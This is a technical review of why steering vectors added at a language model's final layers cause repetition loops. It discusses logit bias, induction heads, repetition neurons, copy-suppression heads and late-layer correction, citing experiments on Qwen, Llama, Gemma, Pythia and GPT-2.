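The result is similar but weaker in Llama. The token closest to the last-layer vector is "final", with a cosine similarity of only 0.12, followed by "Step" with 0.11. If the token vectors pointed in random directions, the best match among Llama's 128,000 tokens would reach about 0.07 by chance, so the vector favors these tokens only slightly. Its main effect was to make "Step" more likely as the first token. Under greedy decoding, the vector barely changed accuracy (21.6% with it and 21.5% without), but adding "Step" to the prompt still helped. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later steps of generation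 because it is still added after the first token. If they are right, a constant push can do harm even when it doesn't cause a loop.

### What changes one layer earlier

A vector at the second-to-last layer passes through one more attention part and one more MLP. The attention part can pass a constant vector on unchanged. A head's attention weights sum to one, so if every value contains the same extra vector s, their average contains s as well, however the head distributes its attention:

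Σ aᵢ(valueᵢ + s) = Σ aᵢ·valueᵢ + s

Here aᵢ is the weight on position i. The equation omits the normalisation at the layer's input and treats the attention weights as unchanged by the edit.

The MLP is different because it is non-linear. The same added vector can activate a neuron in one context and have no effect on it in another, so adding a constant vector to the MLP's input can change its output in a way that depends on the text.

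Sinii and colleagues tested the roles of attention and the MLP in Qwen by inserting the trained vector at different points of the last layer. When they added it after the whole layer, bypassing both, accuracy dropped to about the level of the last-layer vector. When they added it between attention and the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain. A new vector trained at that point reached 38.8%, slightly better than the original. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the MLP, and changes in where the model attends contribute little. The vector still promoted "To" at the start, but it also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" and made line breaks and code comments more likely at suitable places. In Llama, about 70% of the gain survived without attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

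Sinii and colleagues also compared how all of Qwen's vectors change the final residual stream. For each vector, they averaged the change over many tokens, then compared the directions of these averages. The vectors from the first 27 layers all had similar effects, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 between any two. The last-layer vector's effect had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with theirs, so editing the last layer does not simply reproduce the effect of the earlier edits.

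A push from an earlier layer is still partly constant when it reaches the unembedding. Sinii and colleagues measured this as the average cosine similarity between the change at a single token and the average change. The similarity is 1 by definition for the last-layer vector, 0.92 for the vector one layer earlier, 0.71 for layer 14 and 0.57 for layer 0. So even a mid-layer vector acts in considerable part as a fixed bias on the logits.

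Srivastav's Qwen model stayed fluent when edited at layer 23 but looped when edited at layer 24. If Srivastav's vectors behave like the trained ones, the push from layer 23 is almost as constant as the push from layer 24, so constancy alone is unlikely to explain such a sharp change. Differences in the size of the edits, or in how strongly the vectors favour individual tokens, may matter more.

### Does fading the push help?

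If a constant push causes the loop, weakening the push after the first few tokens should prevent it. Xie (2025) tried this in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, using arithmetic word problems and two Gemma 2 models. Each steering vector was a single sparse-autoencoder feature that encourages step-by-step reasoning. At a constant strength of 600, Gemma-2-2B wrote "Since Since Since..." and its accuracy collapsed. At 200, it kept some of its accuracy.

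Xie then let the strength decay with each generated token:

α_t = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

Here t counts the generated tokens from 0, ω sets the speed of the decay, and the exponent k (unrelated to the k above) sets its steepness. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength of the edit is 400, 79, 25, 10 and 5 for the first five tokens, and slightly less than 1 for the eighth. After each edit, the method typically rescales the stream to its original length.

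Decaying steering raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 5.8% to 16.8%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 22.3% to 49.1%. Slower decays, with exponents of 1 or 2, gave worse results than exponents of 3 or 4. As with Qwen, a single word in the prompt worked about as well as steering. "Since" raised the 2B model's accuracy to 16.4%, and "to" raised the 9B model's to 48.7%. Steering at the start was apparently enough, and continuing it added risk without much benefit.

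These results fit the simple explanation, but they don't show that the repetition comes from the push being constant. Over 100 tokens, the strengths in the schedule above add up to about 527, while a constant strength of 400 adds up to 40,000. Fading removes nearly 99% of the total push, so the improvement could come from that reduction. Xie also doesn't report repetition rates, only accuracy and examples of loops.

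Xie's loops came from steering at about four-fifths of the model's depth, not at the final layer. Xie steered at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has five layers after it, and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which has ten. So "Since Since Since" shows that a strong constant push can cause a one-token loop even when several later layers process the push.

### Does stopping it help?

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at ICML 2026, systematically studies such failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers with the usual average of differences between contrasting pairs. The paper distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse, in which the output presumably breaks off early. Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the intended effect.

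Some of the paper's other findings also fit the logit-bias account. Collapse set in abruptly, as one would expect if one token's score suddenly overtook the others. It also depended on the behaviour and on whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. Subtracting v turns the lowest scores in c into the highest, so it favours a different token, perhaps by a much larger or smaller margin. If only the length of the push mattered, adding and subtracting v should do similar damage. The account would also explain truncation if the favoured token happened to be the one that ends the reply.

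The abstract doesn't specify the steered layer, and researchers usually apply CAA near the middle of a model, so the parallels are suggestive but don't establish what happens at the final layer. The same is true of *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), which steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries and found that high steering strengths consistently caused repetition.

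### Interrupting the push without weakening it

A better test of constancy keeps each push at full strength and varies only its timing. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Token, Right Time*, using the same vector, strength and layer throughout. They steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it answered ordinary instructions. Under one rule, they steered randomly chosen tokens. Under another, called CLABS, they measured how far the residual stream already pointed in the desired direction. The further it fell short of the target, at the current token and over recent ones, the more likely they were to steer.

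| Tokens steered | Share steered | Repeated trigram rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.01 | 23.0 |
| Random | 50% | 0.04 | 30.2 |
| Random | 80% | 0.09 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by CLABS | 80% | 0.02 | 26.5 |
| All | 100% | 0.09 | 41.2 |

Steering every token increased repetition, and steering a random half of them increased it much less, which supports the idea that a constant push is harmful. However, the two rules at 80% applied about the same number of equally strong pushes, and the random one caused more than four times as much repetition as the other. The total amount of steering can't explain that difference. It seems to matter whether a token already has the desired property, because pushing it then adds little except distortion.

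The result for the random rule at 80% also conflicts with the simplest version of the logit-bias account. In the worked example, a bias of +8 gave a 72% chance of ten identical tokens in a row. If the push has a 20% chance of being off at each step, and the favored token then returns to its base probability of 0.01, that chance drops to about 8%. Random gaps should therefore break up most long runs, but in the experiment, repetition was no lower than with continuous steering.

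Several features of the experiment make this conflict less serious. Eshraghi and colleagues steered a single layer in the middle of the network, so earlier pushes remained in the cache and could still affect the output during the gaps. They used a repetition penalty in every condition, and a repeated trigram rate of 0.09 is far from a collapse into repetition. That rate is also uncertain by 0.03 in either direction, which could hide a modest improvement.

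To test whether the push alone maintains a loop, a researcher could steer until one begins and then stop. This test would be cleaner at the final layer, because an edit there leaves nothing in the cache. The loop should end at once unless the model is maintaining it in response to the repeated text. None of these studies ran that test.

### Adding the bias to the logits directly

Researchers can also add a bias directly to chosen logits instead of adding a vector. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) use this approach to control reading level, politeness and toxicity. They first compare how often each token occurs in, for example, elementary-level and more advanced texts, and give high scores to tokens that are clearly typical of the target. They lower the scores of rare tokens because their counts are unreliable.

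At each step, the method takes the model's K most probable tokens and picks the few with the highest scores. It adds a constant δ to their logits and leaves the other logits unchanged. In the reading-level test on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy peaked at δ = 1.5, which multiplies a token's odds by about 4.5. GPT-4o, the judge, classified 84.5% of the texts at the intended level, compared with 37.1% with prompting alone.

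The bias is constant in size, but the tokens that receive it change with the context. A steering vector at the final layer boosts the same token most in every context, and at high enough strength the model produces that token even where it makes no sense. With this bias, a token outside the model's top K gets no boost, so the method can't force in a word that the model ranks as very unlikely. The bias is also small, and on its own would raise a token's probability only from 0.01 to 0.04.

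The results don't establish that restricting the bias to plausible tokens prevents loops. An and colleagues generated their texts with an "n-gram repetition penalty of 3". If that is the common setting of this kind, it forbids any sequence of three tokens from appearing twice, which rules out most loops regardless of the bias. The restriction could also fail once a model has repeated a word a few times, because the model may then assign that word a high probability, which puts it back in the top K, where it gets the boost.

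## How does one repeated token become a loop?

Language models tend to copy what is already in their context, and each copy makes the next one more likely. An edit might therefore only need to cause the first few repeats. Copying could also explain repeated phrases and loops in unedited models, which a constant push can't explain by itself.

### Unedited models loop too

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the standard early account in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns and generated the rest with beam search, keeping the 32 most probable candidate continuations at every step. The model wrote "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over. When they instead drew each token at random from the full distribution, the text became incoherent. They also found that the probability of a phrase rose with each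 copy in the context for the vast majority of phrases, long or short, including randomly sampled ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this feedback and named it the self-reinforcement effect. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random-token generator, repeated each sentence 100 times, and fed the result to a 16-layer model. Because they supplied the text themselves, any change in probability came from the context and not from the model's earlier choices. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

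A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised it again until it levelled off. The probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start than for random ones. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences, so it generates the text that reinforces itself most.

The effect is large in other models too. When *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The paper also found that a single repeated token is enough to start the reinforcement. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found the effect in a model's own output, where it was strongest under greedy decoding and weaker under random sampling.

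Loops of this kind are common in small models. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens. It repeated itself in 82% of cases. So if a steered model loops under greedy decoding, readers can infer little about the edit without knowing how often the same model loops unedited.

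### The copying circuit, step by step

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. For example, after the sequence A B … A, it raises the logit of B as the next token.

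The head needs help from an earlier layer, because the position that holds B must carry a record of what came before it. Take the text "the cat sat the", with positions numbered from 1 to 4:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1. It adds information to the stream at "cat" that marks the preceding token as "the".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 4 computes a query from the current token, "the". The query matches the key at position 2 because of that added information.
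3. The head copies "cat" from position 2 and raises its logit.

If the program picks "cat", the same steps at position 5 favour "sat", which followed the first "cat". After "sat", they favour "the", which followed the first "sat". The copying is now back where it started and can continue indefinitely without any further push.

Attention could also explain self-reinforcement, because a head divides its attention among all positions, and matching positions get more weight than the others. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens a matching position gets 20 times the weight of a non-matching one. One match receives 17% of the attention, three matches share 38%, and ten share 69%. Each copy adds a match that points to the same next token, which raises that token's logit. The share can't exceed 100%, which would produce a ceiling like the one that Xu and colleagues measured.

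A one-token loop is harder to start. After the first "cat" in a text, the circuit has no earlier "cat" to copy from. If the text already contains a "cat" followed by "sat", the circuit favours "sat", which works against the loop. Once the text contains "cat cat", the second "cat" carries the information that "cat" came before it, so the head can match that same position and favour a third "cat". An edit therefore has to produce the first repeat without the circuit's help, even though most words rarely follow themselves in ordinary text.

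It is less certain how far this account applies to large models. Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence in small models without MLPs, where removing induction heads greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier context, but their evidence for large models is mainly correlational. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with MLPs and more layers.

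The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another proposal, a 2025 theory called "induction head toxicity". In this theory, induction heads, which do the copying, can dominate the logits and suppress the contributions of other heads, so that the next-token distribution rapidly narrows to the copied token. A large steering vector has a similar effect at the final normalisation, where it shrinks the rest of the residual stream.

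### How copying adds to a push

The earlier example, in which a push of 5 logits raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.60, left out copying. Suppose the token's first occurrence raises its base probability from 0.01 to 0.10, and later occurrences raise it to 0.50.

| Base probability | With a push of 5 logits | Chance of ten in a row | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 2.5 |
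| 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 149 |

The last two columns hold each row's probability constant. Copying raises the base probability from 0.01 to 0.10, which adds 2.4 logits. With the push of 5, the total increase is 7.4 logits. The push alone gives runs of two or three tokens, and a base probability of 0.10 without a push would rarely give even two in a row. Together they make a run of ten more likely than not.

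The table also suggests that a loop could outlast the edit once the copies have raised the base probability close to 1, as with "Answer is A", because removing the push then changes almost nothing. If the push stops while the base probability is still 0.10, the model will probably write something else.

One recent experiment comes close to isolating this second stage. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not yet appeared, into the model's context and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more recurrences in both models they tested. They also found that the word that dominated a loop had usually become more frequent before the loop began. The insertion experiment shows that a word can recur because it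 was put in the context, without continued intervention, although these are speech models and a recurring word isn't yet a loop.

### Why some models loop more readily than others

Researchers disagree about where the tendency to copy comes from. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace it to the training data. They found that repetition in the training text correlates strongly with repetition in the output. When they blocked some of the attention to repeated words during training, the model looped much less. This is causal evidence, though it comes from models they trained themselves.

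Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. The test starts with two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, drops the oldest, and repeats these steps to see where the sequence ends up. The Pythia and GPT-Neo models were trained on the same text, and in nearly all of them the sequence most often ended up at the line break.

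But the two families differed in how often they then repeated a token endlessly. In Pythia-410M, 46% of the starts ended in a token that repeated forever. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, only 4% did, although the line break was the endpoint even more often, for 59% of the starts. Models trained on the same text can evidently differ in whether a token follows itself.

This could explain why the same kind of edit makes one model loop and not another. An edit needs far less strength to cause a loop when it pushes the model towards a token that readily follows itself. However, the test shows the model only two tokens at a time. In a companion study with a window of 16 tokens, the repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models, so the percentages don't apply to normal text.

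### Repetition neurons

The MLPs also play a part. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that become more active during a loop. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A text counted as looping if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and the loop's onset was the point where the sequence appeared for the second time. For each neuron they calculated

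Δ = (average activation in the 30 tokens after onset) − (average activation in the 30 tokens before)

The repetition neurons are those with the largest Δ. In all four models, the last layer contains the most of them, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle group detects the repetition and the last group produces it.

A neuron could score highly because it responds to loops rather than causing them. To test this, the researchers set the repetition neurons to zero in 100 new looping texts per model, starting where the repetition began. This stopped up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than zeroing random neurons.

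They then took 100 texts without loops and added 1.0 to the activations of repetition neurons from the 51st token on. The more neurons they raised, the more texts looped. Raising random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. The researchers attribute these loops to factors such as unstable hidden states. With 500 repetition neurons raised, Gemma-2B's perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 100. The intervention had badly damaged the model by then, so loops at that level don't show that these neurons specifically control repetition.

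In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the intervention began. It first finished its sentence exactly as the unedited model would have, with "a great way to add a touch of class to your kitchen". The unedited model would have continued with "It is also very durable". The edited model instead wrote "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable", which had followed the same words earlier in the text, and then kept alternating between the two sentences.

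Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons make the model more likely to copy earlier text, rather than to produce tokens that are easy to repeat. They don't establish why the change appears only when the sentence ends. One plausible reason is that the unfinished sentence was already following an earlier one, so copying and normal writing produced the same words. Also, a sentence can usually start in several plausible ways, and a small boost to one of them can be enough for greedy decoding to pick it.

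In Pythia, adding 1.0 to a last-layer neuron's activation adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token, much as steering does. This vector holds no information about which sentence came earlier, so if adding it leads to copying, that information must come from elsewhere in the model, for instance from induction heads. In Gemma and Llama, the added vector varies because a second factor that depends on the text scales each neuron's output.

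### Repetition features

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, searched sparse-autoencoder features for the cause of repetition. To choose the layers, they used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". They then steered with each feature at the two layers that contributed most and scored the output for repeated words. They called a feature a repetition feature if its score reached 0.4.

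The table gives scores on questions that ask for lists, where models repeat themselves most. The columns for steered text give the scores after activating either all the repetition features found at a layer or the same number of other features.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Repetition features activated | Other features activated | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
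| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

All six layers lie in roughly the last quarter of their models, so these are late edits that cause repetition. The selection method produces much of the contrast between the two kinds of feature, because a feature counts as a repetition feature only if activating it raised the score, and the comparison features come from those that failed that test.

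Deactivation is better evidence, because Yao and colleagues didn't use it to select the features. It lowered the score at every layer, but the 0.03 drop at Gemma's layer 22 is no larger than the difference between Llama's two unsteered scores, which should be identical.

The features that turned up repeatedly were related to names, times and mathematics. Some of them may work like any constant push towards a small group of words, which is a simpler explanation than a dedicated repetition mechanism. Steering strongly towards names makes a model write names, and the score counts repeated single words whether or not they form a cycle.

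### Identical loops with different causes

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether all loops have the same cause by getting Pythia models to produce the same loop, under greedy decoding, from two kinds of prompt. The "natural" prompts were the openings of ordinary sentences that had led to a loop. The others consisted of the looping phrase written twice, so the model could only continue the pattern.

The model's confidence was high from the start after a natural prompt, but after a bare pattern it started low and rose sharply once the context held about two copies of the pattern. Part of this difference comes from how the prompts were selected, since Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that led to a loop.

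They also translated each attention head's output into token scores and measured how strongly it favoured the loop's next token over the most likely alternative. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 4 and another in layer 9 contributed to both natural loops and bare patterns. After a natural prompt, these two heads reached full strength only when the text contained about two cycles. Among the other heads, many contributed a little to natural loops, while a few accounted for most of the effect in bare patterns, where some heads worked against the repetition.

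The two kinds of loop also behaved differently under random sampling. Mahaut and Franzon used top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. When the prompt already contained several copies of a phrase, the bare patterns mostly kept repeating it, even at high p. The natural loops varied more in what they repeated.

Mahaut and Franzon observed what the heads do but didn't remove any to see whether the loops stopped. Their results still suggest how an edit could start the copying. Text produced under a strong push resembles the bare patterns more than the natural loops, because the unedited model wouldn't have chosen it. If the resemblance holds, the push would have to sustain the repetition for about two cycles before the shared heads could take over the copying.

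The length of the cycle may help distinguish the causes. In most of the unedited Pythia models, loops averaged about 25 tokens, and Xu and colleagues found that their model tended to repeat whole sentences. Xie's steered model, by contrast, wrote "Since Since Since". A single repeated token suggests the push, while a repeated sentence suggests copying. This isn't a firm rule, because the smallest Pythia model also produced very short cycles without any edit.

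### Removing heads and neurons

If induction heads detect a pattern and repetition neurons act on it, removing either should stop loops. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tests this in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper first tests how well the model recognises patterns by giving it ten examples and a new item to label. In one task, the model had to distinguish sequences such as "X H X H" from random letters.

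Disabling 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the model cut recall (the share of patterned items the model labelled correctly) by roughly 40 to 70 percentage points. Disabling the top 3% of induction heads cut it by 50 to 77 points. Disabling both cut it by more than 90 points in three of five tasks.

Doan and colleagues interpret this as a cascade in which the heads activate the neurons. The result of removing both doesn't favour that reading over others. In a strict chain, removing the heads would already silence the neurons, so removing the neurons as well would do little further damage. The extra damage suggests that each group also contributes independently.

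The joint removal was also a test of labelling, where the model gives a one-token answer and can't loop. For actual loops, Doan and colleagues disabled each group separately, starting at the onset of repetition in 100 texts:

- **Late repetition neurons:** removing them reduced the number of looping texts by up to 40%.
- **Induction heads:** removing the top 3% reduced repetition sharply, but removing more brought some of it back. Removing random heads also helped to some extent.
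- **Middle repetition neurons:** removing them reduced repetition with little harm to pattern recognition.

Removing the late neurons had much larger side effects than removing the middle ones. In translation from Czech without examples, it lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by 12 points, compared with less than 1 for the middle neurons. The late neurons evidently affect the model's normal output as well as its loops.

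### Does a late edit act through these parts?

The interventions show that repetition neurons and certain features can cause repetition, and that removing them, or removing induction heads, stops some loops. None of these experiments tests whether removing the heads or neurons stops a loop caused by a steering vector at the final layer, so it is an inference that such an edit works through them.

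An edit after the final layer can affect these parts, including the last layer's repetition neurons, only through the text the model generates. A vector added one layer earlier passes directly through the last layer's MLP. If direct activation of those neurons were the main cause of loops, edits at layer 23 of Srivastav's Qwen model should be at least as dangerous as edits at layer 24. Srivastav found that they were less dangerous, so the large number of repetition neurons in the last layer probably doesn't explain why edits there fail.

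The remaining possibility is that the push starts the loop and copying helps to maintain it. When the edit is at the final layer, researchers could measure the two contributions separately, because the logits before the edit are exactly those the unedited model would compute for the same text. They could compare the repeated token's lead over the highest-scoring other token before and after the edit.

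Suppose that when the loop begins, the unedited model scores another token 4 logits above the repeated one, and the push raises the repeated token by 6 logits relative to the other. The edited model then picks the repeated token by a margin of 2. If the unedited model scores the repeated token 3 logits higher after five copies, copying is now enough to continue the loop without the push. If it still scores the other token 4 logits higher, the loop continues only because of the push.

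To test whether induction heads or repetition neurons sustain the loop, researchers would repeat the same steered generation with them disabled from the loop's onset. For comparison, they would need to disable equal numbers of random heads and neurons, since Doan and colleagues found that removing random heads also reduces repetition. They would also have to check that the text remains coherent, because a model too damaged to copy may stop looping and write nonsense instead.

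## What do the last layers normally do, and can a model recover from an edit made there?

Srivastav's Qwen model wrote fluent text when steered at layer 23 but looped when steered at layer 24. The edit may disrupt work that the late layers do. It's also possible that later layers normally correct part of an edit, and too few of them remain near the end of the model.

The two explanations disagree about how later layers respond to an edit. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v after layer L−1, so that the final layer receives an altered input. The final residual stream is then

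h′(L) = h(L) + v + r

Here h(L) is the unedited stream, and the response r is what the final layer adds with the edit minus what it adds without it. If the researcher adds the same v after layer L instead, r is zero because no layers remain to process the edit.

If disruption is the problem, r does the harm, and the final layer should be the safest of the late layers to steer. The final layer should instead be the most dangerous if the problem is lack of repair, because r normally undoes some of the harm. Weight edits are a separate case because editing the last layer's weights changes what that layer computes.

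### Four stages of work

Lad and colleagues give the most detailed account of what layers do at each depth. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. To delete a layer, they let the residual stream skip it. They did this for every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and compared the resulting next-token predictions with the originals.

With one layer deleted or two swapped, the models typically still made 72–95% of their original top predictions. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Either change to the first layer badly damaged every model. Changes to the last layer also tended to do more harm than changes in the middle, but the amount varied between models.

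Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four overlapping stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join word fragments and nearby words into units | Early attention heads attend mostly to the preceding few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings from context | A simple classifier can best tell a river bank from a robbed bank in the middle layers |
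| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, neurons that promote specific tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and unlikely candidates | In the last layers, neurons that lower specific tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They used the logit lens to follow the prediction as it forms. This method applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives the distribution the model would predict if it stopped there. The distribution stays spread over many tokens until about the model's midpoint and then narrows.

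They classified neurons by multiplying the vector each one adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which shows how the neuron changes each token's logit. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower them for a few. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% depth. In roughly the last 10% of layers, their numbers fall, suppression neurons outnumber them, and the MLPs add longer vectors to the stream.

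The density of prediction and suppression neurons differs a lot between model families. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2. An edit at the same relative depth could therefore disturb many more of these neurons in one model than in another.

The damage from deleting the last layer fits both explanations. The layer's work is missing, and no later layer can make up for it.

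### Does damage to this work cause repetition?

Damaging the late layers doesn't necessarily make a model repeat itself. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, some models spread their predictions over many tokens, while the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Random sampling from a spread-out distribution produces varied nonsense. Greedy decoding could still produce a loop if the same token ranked slightly ahead at every step, but Lad and colleagues didn't test this because they scored single predictions on existing text.

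They found further evidence for this by running blocks of five layers twice instead of once. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident, and repeating those at 80–90% depth also improved benchmark scores. If extra sharpening raises confidence, less sharpening should lower it, and lower confidence by itself makes loops less likely under sampling.

Damage to the last layers could favour repetition by disabling neurons that make a repeated token less likely or limit the model's confidence. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons adjust the confidence of the final prediction. They infer this from the neurons' weights and location in the model.

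Because of the final normalisation, a neuron can also lower the model's confidence without favouring any token. It does this by adding a vector that is at right angles to the rest of the stream and that the unembedding converts into almost no change in any logit. The vector lengthens the stream, as a steering vector does, so the normalisation shrinks all the logits. If the vector is as long as the rest of the stream, odds of 148 to 1 between two tokens fall to about 34 to 1.

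An edit that switched this neuron off would restore the odds of 148 to 1. If the leading token is already a repeat, sampling would then escape the loop less often. Greedy decoding would not change, since shrinking all the logits equally leaves the same token with the highest logit.

Steering after the final layer can't switch these neurons off, because they have already run. The vector can only outweigh their results.

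### A head that suppresses copying

The clearest example of late work that holds back repetition is an attention head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10. Counting from 0, that is the eleventh of the model's 12 layers. The head works against the kind of copying that induction heads do, in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
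2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To test this account, McDougall and colleagues first analysed the weights directly. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. They also gave the head an idealised query representing the prediction of a single token. In 95.7% of cases, the head attended more strongly to that token than to any other in the vocabulary.

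They then removed everything the head does except these steps and ran the model on web text. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and the idealised query doesn't fully match the one the head receives in real text.

If an edit disabled this head, the model would copy more, and each copy would make the next one more likely. McDougall and colleagues measured predictions on existing text, so we don't yet know whether removing the head causes loops. Their detailed evidence comes from one head in a small model, but they also report evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, a common training technique. Mahaut and Franzon found that some heads in Pythia worked against repetition, which suggests that GPT-2 isn't unique.

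The head's position matters for steering because the head can respond to a prediction only if that prediction is in the residual stream when the head runs. Suppose a steered model has just written "cat", and the vector makes another "cat" more likely. If researchers add the vector before the head's layer, the head may detect the prediction, attend to the first "cat" and lower the logit for "cat". If they add it after the final layer, the head never receives the prediction. The vector then bypasses copy suppression without damaging it, and the model loses a response that would have countered the repetition.

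### Late layers store the prediction as a direction

Haim and McNamee (2026) tested what an edit has to change at each depth to alter the next token in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is", covering every combination of twelve months and twelve intervals. They looked only at the logits of the twelve months.

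They made two kinds of edit at every layer:

- **Editing the question:** they shifted the state of a word in the prompt, for instance from "March" towards "May". This worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers.
- **Editing the answer:** they shifted the state of the prompt's last token towards states that usually lead to another answer. This worked in roughly the last third.

Adding a vector normally changes both the length and the direction of the stream. Replacing only the direction of the last token's state, while keeping its length, still changed the answer when the edit was made in the last third of the layers. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer. Changing the direction of the state at a word in the prompt also failed to change the answer at any depth, so a new direction is enough only at some token positions.

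Haim and McNamee explain this with a formula that applies the unembedding directly to the final residual stream. In the formula, a longer stream vector makes the model more confident but doesn't change how it ranks the tokens. However, the formula omits the model's final normalisation, which discards the vector's length, so changing only the length at the final layer can't affect the output.

The result helps explain why late edits control the next word so directly. A steering vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by 45 degrees, and in the last third of the model that turn can change the answer. In Srivastav's Qwen model, the last third starts at about layer 17, which matches the layer at which steering began to switch the language. But this doesn't explain why loops appeared only at layer 24. The test also covered just one task with one-word answers, and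 the researchers edited each prompt once, so it couldn't produce a loop.

### Late layers correct some wrong answers

If late layers correct mistakes, weakening those layers should expose the mistakes. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested this with 278 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in an element, such as a negation, that reverses the correct answer.

At each layer, Deng used the logit lens to calculate a margin, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other:

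D(l) = margin in prompt A at layer l − margin in prompt B at layer l

The subtraction removes any general preference for one of the two words. For example, final margins of +4 and −3 give a D of 7. Margins of −0.5 and +0.7 halfway through the model give a D of −1.2, so the wrong answers are ahead by 1.2 logits at that depth. Deng calls this a "wrong-dip".

The dips appeared in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that got at least 97% of the pairs right in the end. The logit lens can mislead, so Deng also copied mid-layer states into a neutral prompt, where they pushed the model towards the wrong word. By this measure, the average dip was 0.30 in Qwen2.5-7B but 0.02 in Llama-3-8B, although the logit lens had given 0.72 for Llama. Late correction evidently varies a lot between model families.

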